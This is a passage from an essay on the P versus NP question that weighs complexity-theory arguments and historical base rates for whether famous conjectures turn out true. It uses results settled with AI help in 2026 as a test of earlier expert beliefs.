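Now suppose the oracle has a secret list that contains, for each length n, either one randomly chosen string of n bits or none. When you give it a string, it tells you whether that string is on the list. If somebody claims the list has a string of length 300, they can show you the string and you can check it with one question. To find it yourself, you might have to ask about nearly all 2^300 possibilities, which is why P ≠ NP with this oracle.

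A proof that relativizes would hold for both oracles. Since P = NP relative to the first and P ≠ NP relative to the second, no such proof can settle whether P = NP.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier in the 1990s. Many proofs that a function needs large circuits identify a property that random functions usually have and easy functions never do. If a computer can test for the property quickly enough, given a table of all the function's values, the proof is called natural. Modern cryptography relies on easily computed functions that no fast test can distinguish from random ones, but a natural proof would provide such a test. So if strong enough cryptography exists, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs large circuits. As Aaronson puts it, a proof would have to show that NP-complete problems are hard because they *don't* look like random functions.

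The two barriers explain why r is small without settling whether P = NP, so people who believe P ≠ NP shouldn't worry much about the lack of a proof. The barriers affect q less, because an algorithm that exploited the particular structure of 3SAT wouldn't have to relativize.

Barriers can also apply to searches for algorithms, and they make a failed search less informative. The matrix multiplication exponent is the power of n in the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices. For decades, the best upper bounds on it came from applying related methods to algebraic objects named after Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. In *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication*, Alman proved that even a very general version of those methods, applied to those objects, can't give an exponent below 2.16805. This didn't show that the true exponent was about 2.17, because another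 approach might have gone lower, and these methods might never have got that far. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent is 2.25.

### The other things P = NP would make true

Aaronson's multiple-surprises argument is that P = NP would imply many other astonishing things. Factoring would be easy, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of its unsatisfiability, and NP-complete problems would be no harder in the worst case than on average. In a comment on the post, he describes the argument as a consistency check. Someone who gives P = NP a 20% probability but gives short proofs of unsatisfiability only 5% has made a mistake somewhere.

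He adds that if the consequences seem independent, your credence in P = NP should be no higher than the product of their probabilities. Six independent consequences at 50% each would give less than 2%. But these consequences aren't independent, because a single fast algorithm for 3SAT would make them all true, so the product can be far too low a limit. The probability of the least likely consequence is still a valid upper limit. A commenter, Douglas, also objected that each consequence is much less surprising than P = NP itself. If so, the check doesn't help anyone who had already thought the consequences through.

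Another of the ten arguments starts from the theorem that P ≠ EXP, which means that computers with exponential time can solve more problems than computers with polynomial time. Since P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE and PSPACE in EXP, at least one of these three steps must be a real increase in power. If one is, Aaronson asks, why not all of them? The theorem gives only modest support for P ≠ NP. If you started by giving each step an independent 50% chance of being real, learning that at least one of them is would raise the probability of P ≠ NP only to 4/7, or about 57%.

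The argument about circuits that changed Lipton's mind in 2017 goes roughly as follows. Consider functions that take k bits and return one bit. A counting argument shows that most of them need circuits of nearly 2^k gates, but nobody can point to a simple example. If P = NP, a computer could find the first such function on an ordered list in time polynomial in 2^k. Let k = (log n)². The search then takes about n^(log n) steps or a fixed power of that, which is only a little more than polynomial time. It gives a problem that no polynomial-sized circuits can solve. For decades, researchers have been unable to prove this kind of lower bound on circuits, and Lipton found it jarring that such strong results would "just drop from the sky".

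This doesn't clearly count against P = NP. Most theorists already believe lower bounds of this general kind, so they aren't surprising consequences. The argument does suggest that a *proof* of P = NP would be hard to find. That makes it less surprising that nobody has found one, which lowers q and weakens the case against P = NP.

### Algorithms and hardness proofs that meet exactly

In his 2014 post, Aaronson puts most weight on a different pattern, which he calls an "invisible electric fence". For many problems, the best known algorithm stops exactly where a hardness proof begins, and if either had gone slightly further, P would equal NP.

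Suppose a region has n villages, each possible clinic site would serve some of them, and you want to serve every village with as few clinics as possible. This is the set cover problem. A simple method is to keep choosing the site that would serve the most unserved villages. If the best plan uses k sites, those sites together serve all the remaining villages, so at least one of them serves at least 1/k of those villages. After t choices, at most n(1 − 1/k)^t villages remain. This is less than n × e^(−t/k), which falls to 1 when t reaches k ln n, so no villages remain by then. The method therefore needs at most about ln n times as many clinics as the best plan, or 6.9 times as many for 1,000 villages.

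Irit Dinur and David Steurer used completely different methods to complete a proof, begun by Dana Moshkovitz, that no fast algorithm can guarantee 0.99 ln n, or any other fixed fraction of ln n, unless P = NP. The simple method guarantees better than 1.01 ln n, so proving the same result for 1.01 ln n would have shown that P = NP.

3SAT has a similar limit. If every condition involves three different variables and you set each variable by tossing a coin, each condition has a one in eight chance of failing, so on average you satisfy 7/8 of them. Fast algorithms can guarantee this fraction. Johan Håstad proved that if a fast algorithm could guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8, even if only for formulas that have a solution, then P would equal NP.

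If P = NP, such coincidences are hard to explain, because the people who design algorithms and the people who prove hardness aren't coordinating to avoid the answer. Aaronson adds that he knows of no cases where two unrelated results nearly combined to prove P ≠ NP.

For some problems, the best guarantee from a fast algorithm doesn't match the best proven limit. In the vertex cover problem, you choose as few members of a network as possible so that every link has a chosen member at one end. A fast algorithm guarantees a choice at most 2 times the smallest possible size, but Dinur and Shmuel Safra proved only that guaranteeing a factor below 1.36 is NP-hard. The Unique Games Conjecture, a hardness assumption that theorists have used to prove such limits, would close the gap at exactly 2. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak judged the conjecture partly by how natural the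 world would be if it were true. He cited in its favor Prasad Raghavendra's theorem that, if the conjecture holds, a large family of problems divides neatly into easy and NP-hard ones. This turned out to be a good sign, since OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in 2026.

But the same pattern also misled Aaronson. He, Moshkovitz and Russell Impagliazzo had studied free games, which are puzzles for two cooperating players who can't communicate. They found an algorithm that approximately solves a game of size N in about N^(log N) steps, and a way to turn a 3SAT formula with n variables into a game of size about 2^√n. Together these solve 3SAT in about (2^√n)^√n = 2^n steps, no better than trying every possibility. Had the games been of size 2^(n^(1/3)), the total would have been 2^(n^(2/3)), an enormous saving. Aaronson took such near misses as strong evidence for ETH, the hypothesis that 3SAT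 requires exponential time. The October 2026 algorithm refuted ETH, though by a small margin. The near misses had shown roughly the limits of the known methods, and a new method went beyond those limits. The evidence for P ≠ NP includes many more near misses, all of which still stand, but they should count for less than they seemed to in 2014.

Playing devil's advocate, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested how the pattern could be real even if P = NP. The fence might separate NP-complete problems only from the familiar kinds of polynomial-time algorithm, while other kinds could solve them. This fits with Harrow's worry that researchers keep using the same few ideas. Gowers himself firmly believes P ≠ NP, and he thought that someone who started at 50% should end up at about 99.9% after seeing all the evidence.

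Lipton and Regan tried to test Aaronson's argument on history. Before 1979 nobody had a proven fast algorithm for linear programming or for the broader class of semidefinite programs. If theorists had known then how much such an algorithm would achieve on NP-complete problems, they might have seen a fence there too. One example is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 88% of the maximum number of links, while guaranteeing more than about 94% is proven to be NP-hard. A commenter replied that Aaronson's examples have no gap like this, and that the comparison would at most suggest a fence between semidefinite programming and NP. Regan conceded that the examples had weaknesses.

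### Lipton, Viola and past surprises

Lipton's argument that experts have guessed wrong before draws partly on his own work. He once tried to prove that a program which can remember only a few states at a time can't determine which side has a majority in a vote without taking impractically long. David Barrington proved that it can. In *Barrington Gets Simple*, Lipton recalls that most people who had worked on the problem had been sure it couldn't. One of the theorems he considers weak support for P ≠ NP is that quickly checkable evidence helps computers that run in linear time. The theorem holds for only one design of machine, and theorists can't extend it even to n² steps.

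Emanuele Viola goes further. According to the *About the Author* note on him in *Theory of Computing*, he worried about the question for half his life and has decided that he believes P = NP. Like Lipton, he cites past surprises, and he adds that researchers have found many more important algorithms than lower bounds.

On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow answered in 2018 that this is like expecting your lottery ticket to win because other people have won. The surprises are better known than the far more numerous theorems that went as expected. He also thought we should expect more algorithms than lower bounds anyway, because algorithms are easier to find. Both replies are good. He also argued that complexity theory had seen no surprises of that size since the early 1990s, but that argument can no longer be used after the refutations of October 2026.

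### When a bound looks too simple to improve

Mathematicians sometimes suspect that a bound cannot be improved because its constant is simple. Gasarch discusses one example, the metric travelling salesman problem, in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). The problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, where going directly from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a fast algorithm whose tour is at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest.

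The 3/2 comes from adding two costs:

1. Connect all the cities with the cheapest possible network of roads. This costs no more than the best tour, because removing one road from the tour leaves a network that still connects everything.
2. Some cities now have an odd number of roads, and you can't make a round trip that uses every road once until you fix this. Pair these cities up as cheaply as possible and add a road between each pair. The best tour, skipping all other cities, consists of two such pairings, so the cheaper one costs at most half the tour.

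You can then follow all the roads in a round trip, skipping any city you have already visited, for a total of at most 1 + 1/2.

Some people thought 3/2 was optimal and tried to prove that any improvement would imply P = NP. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan showed that 3/2 is not optimal by lowering the guarantee by about 10^−36. If the best tour were as long as the observable universe is wide, the improvement would be less than a nanometer. Nobody thinks the new constant is optimal either, and Klein told Gasarch that he expects 4/3, another simple number.

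The derivation shows why the argument from simplicity is weak. The constant is simple because the analysis is simple, and an easy analysis of a suboptimal method often gives a simple number too. The table shows which of several simple bounds had a matching proof of hardness.

| Problem | Simple bound | Matching hardness proof when the bound was the record? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
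| Set cover | ln n times the best | Yes | Final unless P = NP |
| 3SAT, satisfying as many conditions as possible | 7/8 | Yes | Final unless P = NP |
| Metric travelling salesman | 3/2 times the best | No | Improved in 2020 |
| 3SUM | n² steps | No | Improved in 2026 |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | n log n steps | No | Improved in 2026 |
| Multiplying two matrices | n^2.25 steps | Not at first | Proved final in 2026 |

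Multiplying whole numbers is the closest parallel to the travelling salesman case. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that n log n steps would be enough, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven proved it in 2019. OpenAI's model then reduced the power of log n from 1 to 1 − 2^−82, and others have since lowered the 82 to 14.38.

Gasarch's opposite rule, that an ugly constant probably isn't final, has worked better. He thought the earlier matrix multiplication exponent of 2.37117 was too ugly to be the true one, and he was right. An ugly constant usually means that someone has tuned a method to its limit, and a better method would give a different number.

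## How famous conjectures turned out before 2026

People picked most of the bounds and conjectures above after learning how they turned out. Estimating a base rate requires a fairer list, and no such list covers all of mathematics. Several collections can partly substitute for one, but some record only whether a question was settled, not which way.

### Counting proofs and disproofs

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most direct figure. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, about a quarter of the results that humans found over the past decade were counterexamples. If the rest were all proofs, about three in four of the settled conjectures were true. Ranking by mentions avoids judging which problems are important, but it still selects for fame. The figure also isn't evidence about the problems that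 stayed open.

A larger collection is erdosproblems.com, a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing Paul Erdős's problems in 2023. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom started with a couple hundred for his own use and kept adding more. Where Erdős had been unclear, Bloom chose the most sensible version. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory.

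In April 2024, Bloom's Erdős problems site had 589 problems, of which 159 (27%) were solved, according to a MetaFilter post by escabeche (2024), *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*. By September 2025, 352 of 992 (35%) were resolved, according to Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. The count rose by 193, but mathematicians solved fewer than that in those 17 months. Bloom was still adding entries, and some of the problems newly marked as solved had been solved years earlier. Quanta Magazine reports that Problem 333 was still marked open on Christmas Day 2025, when a user pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977.

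Willems also gives the split between proofs and disproofs, but for October 17, 2026:

| Status | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Proved | 336 |
| Disproved | 139 |
| Solved in some other way | 101 |
| Open or otherwise unresolved | 645 |

The third row is for questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as how large something can be. Disproofs make up 29% of the first two rows, close to djbinder's quarter. But the resolved total had grown by 224 since September 2025, and AI systems produced many of the new entries. If a tenth of those 224 were disproofs, the original 352 included about 117 disproofs, or 33%, but if half were, it included only 27, or 8%. So we can't work out the rate before AI systems began contributing from this table.

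A count like this also gives every problem the same weight, so an obscure question that everyone had forgotten counts as much as one that people worked on for decades. Bloom, a co-author of *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), has criticized people who use the list to measure AI progress, because the problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much people had worked on them.

Some entries don't have a single outcome. The answer to Problem 741 depends on what Erdős meant by "density". An AI agent disproved it on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading is still open. In Huschenbeth's discussion thread *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (2026), Bloom wrote that a problem's status is only a summary and "sometimes somewhat arbitrary". For example, it is partly a matter of taste whether a problem counts as solved when somebody has proved it for all large numbers and checking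 the rest would take a finite but possibly enormous computation.

### How long conjectures stay open

In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. They based this on how long 18 famous problems had taken to solve. A reader objected that the sample included only solved problems. Leaving out open problems can make the typical time look much too short. For example, if nine problems each took 30 years and nine others have been open for 200, counting only the solved ones gives a typical time of 30 years.

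Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to do better by including open problems. They took Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and found usable dates for 144. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60 and 84 were still open. The 60 include refuted conjectures, but Hisano and Sornette don't report how many. In the simplest model that fitted the data, a conjecture has a 1% chance of being settled each year, so the average wait is 100 years.

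They didn't trust this model very far. The number of new conjectures had been growing by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population, and several different models fitted about equally well. The list also seemed to be missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle, since a conjecture that somebody proves after five years rarely becomes famous enough to be included.

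Hisano and Sornette used their model to estimate a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. This seems to be the chance of solving a problem posed in 1971 within 53 years, since 1 − e^(−0.53) is 41%. But by 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. In a model with the same 1% chance every year, those years don't affect the chance of a solution in the remaining 12, which is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

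AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, did a similar study because open theoretical problems in AI might resemble open problems in mathematics. It collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and checked them again in 2020 (Bergal 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). To include conjectures that were still open, it used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

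Here is how the method works on 100 invented conjectures, all at least ten years old:

1. Mathematicians settle 10 of them within ten years, so 90% are still open at that age.
2. Of the 90 left, 40 are less than twenty years old. Nobody knows yet whether they will still be open at twenty, so the next step leaves them out.
3. Mathematicians settle 5 of the other 50 between the ages of ten and twenty, so 90% of those stay open.
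4. The estimated share still open after twenty years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

Counting each open conjecture for the years it has been open so far gave a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of all notable conjectures are still open at that age. Hisano and Sornette's estimate that 1% of open conjectures are solved each year gives a half-life of only 69 years. Both studies started from Wikipedia, so they share its biases. Bergal suspects, for instance, that people remember an old conjecture more easily if somebody solved it.

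With a half-life of 117 years, 37% of notable conjectures would still be open after 167 years, the age of the Riemann hypothesis when it was proved, and about 72% after 55 years, the present age of P versus NP. Waits this long are not unusual for famous conjectures, so they give little reason to suspect that a conjecture is false or unprovable.

Using a list published in advance also keeps open cases in the count. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, follows several such lists.

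| List | Published | Problems | Settled before 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Hilbert's problems | 1900 | 28, counting some parts separately | 12 |
| Stephen Smale's problems | 1998 | 18 | 4 |
| Millennium Prize Problems | 2000 | 7 | 1 |
| Ben Green's open problems | 2018 | 101 | 13 |
| The Open Problems Project (computational geometry) | Added to over time | 78 | 17 |

Nine of Hilbert's 28 problems are too vague or disputed for METR to classify, or have only partial answers. The lists also overlap. Smale's list includes the Poincaré conjecture, which is the only settled Millennium problem, as well as P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. Many entries are requests for an algorithm or a theory, not statements that could be true or false. The lists are therefore useful for estimating how often mathematicians settle hard problems, but hardly useful for estimating how often conjectures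 are true.

### What people believed in five cases

None of these collections records what mathematicians expected before the answer was known. We have to look for that in individual cases, which can't give us a rate.

Ancient Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, and failed. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine claims to have trisected the angle, squared the circle, doubled the cube or built a perpetual motion machine. Pierre Wantzel didn't prove that trisection is impossible until 1837. A ruler and compass can produce only lengths that you can calculate from 1 using ordinary arithmetic and repeated square roots. Trisecting an angle of 60° would produce the length cos 20°, which solves 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, and Wantzel showed that no length a ruler and compass can produce solves this equation.

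So the Academy had relied on a failed search, and it was proved right 62 years later. But the impossibility depends on the tools. Archimedes had already trisected angles with a compass and a ruler with two marks on it.

Mathematicians had several kinds of reason to believe Fermat's last theorem, which turned out to be true. By 1993 computers had confirmed it for every exponent up to four million. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet, building on an idea of Gerhard Frey, had also proved that any counterexample would contradict the modularity conjecture, a statement about certain cubic equations that number theorists already believed for other reasons. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, then proved enough of the modularity conjecture in 1994 to establish Fermat's last theorem. Number theorists had been right to believe the modularity conjecture, but Ribet later said that he had been one of the many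 people who wrongly thought it was completely out of reach.

The Hirsch conjecture turned out to be false. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that on a solid with d dimensions and n flat faces, you can get from any corner to any other by travelling along at most n − d edges. A cube has three dimensions and six faces, for example, and you can get between any two corners along at most three edges. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a counterexample with 43 dimensions and 86 faces, in which one trip needs at least 44 edges.

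Santos's solid exceeded the limit by one edge. It refuted the conjecture as Hirsch had stated it, but a weaker version that allows much longer trips lasted until an AI system refuted it in 2026. There had been some reason to doubt the limit for finite shapes since 1967, when Victor Klee and David Walkup found that it fails in four dimensions for shapes that extend to infinity.

Connes's embedding problem comes from a passing remark in a 1976 paper. Alain Connes could approximate certain infinite algebraic objects by finite matrices in some cases, and he wrote that this apparently "ought to" be possible in every case. In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen showed that he was wrong, using a result from computer science. They studied games in which two cooperating players can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles. One procedure estimates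 the players' best chance of winning from below, and another estimates it from above. If Connes had been right, the two estimates would always converge to the same value, and a computer could find the chance to any accuracy. The five proved that doing this for every game is as hard as the halting problem, which no computer can solve.

The Connes embedding conjecture counts as a refuted conjecture, but it is hard to say how confident mathematicians had been in it. Connes suggested it by analogy with a case he understood, and later researchers usually called it a problem rather than a conjecture.

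The continuum hypothesis can't be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, unless those axioms contradict each other. Georg Cantor proposed in 1878 that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all points on a line. Kurt Gödel proved in the late 1930s that ZFC can't refute this, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that ZFC can't prove it. Gödel suspected that the hypothesis was false, but nobody can tell whether he was right unless mathematicians agree on new axioms that decide the question.

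Such cases seem to be rare among concrete problems. Willems lists 12 Erdős problems, about 1% of the total, that are known to be unprovable in ZFC, irrefutable in it, or both. Willems counts them as unresolved, while Huschenbeth points out that Bloom's site colors them green, for solved.

For some conjectures, proving the third outcome would still show whether the conjecture is true. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and checking that number would refute the conjecture. So a proof that the conjecture can't be refuted from the axioms would show that it is true.

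### Why the settled cases mislead

Mathematicians usually test a guess before they publish it, and most guesses that fail an easy test never get a name. Even published failures can fade from memory. People remember Fermat's last theorem, which turned out to be true, but mostly forget that he also believed 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime for every n. The first five values, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are prime, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler found that the next one, 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641. A high success rate for famous conjectures is therefore weak evidence that a guess nobody has examined is true.

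Some lists include only conjectures that were proved. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) has a table of mathematical conjectures since 1960 that names who proved each one and has no column for refutations. That suits a study of how knowledge grows, but anyone who used the table to estimate how often conjectures turn out to be true would conclude that they always do.

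Leaving out open cases can bias the rate in either direction. The next table shows two scenarios for 100 hypothetical conjectures, 80 true and 20 false, after fifty years. In the first scenario, counterexamples are easy to find, and mathematicians have refuted 80% of the false conjectures but proved only 30% of the true ones. In the second, counterexamples are hard to find, and mathematicians have refuted 10% of the false conjectures and proved 60% of the true ones.

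| | True | False | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 conjectures | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Easy counterexamples: settled | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| Easy counterexamples: still open | 56 | 4 | 93% |
| Hard counterexamples: settled | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| Hard counterexamples: still open | 32 | 18 | 64% |

Settled conjectures are a misleading guide to how likely an open one is to be true. When counterexamples are easy to find, most false conjectures fail early, so those still open are more likely to be true than the record suggests. When counterexamples are hard to find, the record looks excellent because the false conjectures haven't been refuted yet. Mertens's conjecture is an example of the second case, since its first counterexample lies beyond the range computers have checked.

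Nobody knows which story is closer to the truth for famous conjectures in general, and there are enough open cases for this to matter. If three-quarters (45) of Hisano and Sornette's 60 settled conjectures were true, the share of true conjectures in the whole list could be anywhere from 31% (45 of 144) to 90% (129 of 144), depending on how the 84 open ones turn out. The extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out takes evidence about the open conjectures themselves, like the evidence number theorists have for Goldbach.

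We also can't read djbinder's figure of one quarter as an error rate, because a counterexample shows that a statement was false, not that experts believed it. Some problems are questions with no predicted answer, and some conjectures lose their supporters long before anyone refutes them. If experts had expected every proof and half of the counterexamples, they would have been right 87.5% of the time, although only 75% of the conjectures were true. They could also have been right less than 75% of the time, if they had doubted enough of the true conjectures. To find out how often experts are wrong, we need to know what they thought before each result came in.

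## The results of 2026 as a test of expert belief

To judge experts fairly, we need beliefs they wrote down before the answers were known. The results of 2026 are unusually good for this because AI systems settled many old conjectures within a few months, and for several of them we have estimates, slides or drafts from the years just before. Most of the people who held those beliefs can also still tell us what they had expected.

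### 372 results in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that an unreleased model had tried. According to Aaronson (2026) in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, each solved problem took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro-level computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Of the 372, 42% came with a complete formal proof. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

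The 372 solved problems aren't a random sample of open problems, because the model solved only the ones it could and left about 90% of the list open. But nobody picked them after the fact for being famous or surprising, which makes them a better sample than most collections of settled conjectures.

Counterexamples make up 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, but the share of conjectures that were false could be higher or lower. It could be higher because the 372 include partial results, which don't settle anything. If every counterexample fully settled its problem, counterexamples were a third of the roughly 234 full solutions. It could also be higher because refuting a conjecture that something exists takes a general proof that no such thing exists, rather than a counterexample. It could be lower because some of the 78 may have answered questions on which nobody had predicted an answer.

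djbinder compares AI systems with people on the 300 most-mentioned open problems. About a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, against a quarter of the human results over the past decade. If AI systems were mainly good at hunting for counterexamples, their share should have been higher. So there is no sign here that mathematicians had been sitting on a large stock of false conjectures that only a machine could expose.

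A much smaller test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, has the advantage that Thomas Bloom chose its problems in advance. It consists of 68 conjectures, each stated in Lean so that a model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. Across all attempts, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved three of the conjectures and disproved two. Both disproofs went against what Erdős had expected.

One result concerned a problem from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious one. It is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. Powers of 2 such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model disproved this by showing that no fraction works, however small.

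The other was a conjecture by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi about coloring infinite networks so that linked members always get different colors. Suppose that two colors are enough for any n members once at most f(n) well-chosen links between them are removed. They suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colors, however slowly f(n) grew toward infinity. The model refuted this by finding an f(n) that grows so slowly that three colors are always enough.

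If a quarter of such conjectures are false, at least two in five would be disproved about 37% of the time, so two disproofs out of five would not be surprising.

### Nine statements and what people thought of them

For individual conjectures, we can look at documents that predate the result. Gasarch's draft from about 2024 describes three hardness assumptions, about 3SUM, APSP and 3SAT, as widely believed. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) describes ETH and its strong form, SETH, the same way. But *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, the abstract of a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, said there was no consensus on either hypothesis, as with the Unique Games Conjecture.

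The disagreement about ETH may come from the authors having different people in mind. Researchers who need an assumption for their own theorems have a reason to call it widely believed, and they may never have tried to refute it. The talk, by contrast, was about the hypotheses themselves.

| Statement | Belief before the result | Outcome | Date in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | Farmer saw no good reason for doubt in 2022, though Littlewood had thought it false in 1962 | True | November 20 |
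| VP ≠ VNP | Valiant's conjecture, which Aaronson discussed in 2014 | True | November 23 |
| L = BPL | Williams gave 95% to the slightly weaker L = RL in 2018 | True | October 6 |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Experts split, according to IAS | True | October 6 |
| 3SUM conjecture | Widely believed, according to Gasarch's draft | False | October 5 |
| APSP conjecture | Widely believed, according to Gasarch's draft | False | October 5 |
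| ETH | 70% from Williams, "widely believed" in 2025, no consensus according to IAS | False | October 26 |
| Matrix multiplication exponent is 2 | A common expectation, but nobody seems to have polled it | False (it is 9/4) | November 24 |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Gil Kalai led a public online effort to prove it in 2010 | False | November 24 |

Five of the nine conjectures are false, but this isn't an error rate, because the nine are among the most discussed results and people talk more about surprises. The whole October 6 release is a better guide to how often conjectures fail, and about a fifth of its results were counterexamples.

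The evidence for the last two beliefs is thin. Trying to prove a conjecture doesn't require much confidence in it, as Williams showed by spending years trying to refute SETH. The belief about matrix multiplication has at least some support from a 2005 paper in which Henry Cohn, Robert Kleinberg, Balázs Szegedy and Christopher Umans proposed two conjectures. Either one would have implied an exponent of 2, so both must now be false.

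### The beliefs that held up

The Riemann hypothesis had the most varied evidence in its favor, including trillions of checked zeros and a random model. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement on his website, along with a formal proof of 17 million lines.

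L is the class of problems that a computer with very little memory can solve, and BPL is the class it can solve if it may also flip coins and make occasional errors. Someone lost in a maze, for example, can wander at random while remembering only where they are, and will probably reach the exit eventually if there is one. In 2005 Omer Reingold proved that coins aren't needed for mazes. L = BPL means that they aren't needed for any problem in BPL.

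The VP ≠ VNP conjecture concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. An n-by-n table has n! such products, and their alternating signs make a shortcut possible for the determinant. Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. Anthropic's model proved that the number of operations needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. The proven lower bound, roughly n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), exceeds fixed powers only narrowly. The proof leaves open most of the looser claim that the permanent is much harder to compute than the determinant.

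The Unique Games Conjecture is about equations of the form x − y = b, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, like hours on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because once you guess one variable, the equations determine the others one after another. Subhash Khot conjectured that when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard for large enough p.

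Aaronson recalls that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted this conjecture, though many of her colleagues did. It is hard to judge experts as a group when they disagree like this, because if half lean each way, the group has made no prediction for a proof to confirm or refute. A proof does make those who believed the conjecture, like Moshkovitz, look better, but only on that one conjecture.

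### 3SUM and APSP

You could solve 3SUM by checking every trio of the n numbers for a sum of zero, which takes about n³/6 steps. A faster method starts by sorting the list.

Take −7, −3, 1, 2, 5 and 8. To cancel the −7, you need two other numbers that add up to 7.

1. Put one finger on the smallest remaining number, −3, and one on the largest, 8. They add up to 5, which is too small, so move the left finger up to 1.
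2. Now 1 + 8 = 9, which is too large, so move the right finger down to 5.
3. 1 + 5 = 6 is too small, so move the left finger up to 2.
4. 2 + 5 = 7, so −7, 2 and 5 add up to zero.

Each move rules out one number, so a pass takes at most n moves. You might need a pass for each number on the list, which gives about n² moves in total.

For decades, people improved on n² only slightly. In an interview with The Peterman Post before the 2026 result, Williams explained that moving the fingers over whole groups of numbers at a time divides n² by something like a logarithm. He also mentioned a special model of computation in which about n^1.5 steps are enough. That could have been a hint that n² wasn't a natural limit, but nobody knew how to get the same saving on an ordinary computer.

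The 3SUM conjecture ruled out every fixed power below 2, so even an algorithm that took n^1.9999 steps would refute it.

The standard method for APSP, the shortest-routes problem, considers possible stopovers one at a time. For each one, it checks whether going through it would shorten the best route so far between each pair of places. With n stopovers and about n² pairs, this takes about n³ steps. The APSP conjecture was that no method could reduce the exponent to any fixed number below 3.

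The case for both conjectures relied heavily on failed searches. In her 2016 slides, *A Fine-Grained Approach to Algorithms and Complexity*, Vassilevska Williams described hard problems of this general type as having simple, often brute-force algorithms and "no improvements in many decades". Ten years later, she and Josh Alman wrote the paper that refuted both conjectures, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model.

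The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP with whole-number distances. If we ignore constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm is about 1.1% faster than an n² algorithm on a list of a million numbers. It becomes twice as fast when n^0.0008 reaches 2, at n = 2^1250, or about 10^376. The APSP algorithm becomes twice as fast as an n³ algorithm on a network of about 10^602 places.

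### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the dinner party puzzle, 300 guests give 2^300 possible lists. Long before 2026, algorithms for 3SAT were faster than checking every list, but they still took exponential time. Williams's *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* gives a general record from 1997, an algorithm that takes about 2^(n − n/k) steps for n guests, apart from a polynomial factor, if each condition has at most k entries. For 3SAT that is 2^(2n/3), or about 10^60 steps for 300 guests. Later algorithms reduced the exponent to about 0.39n, or about 10^35 steps.

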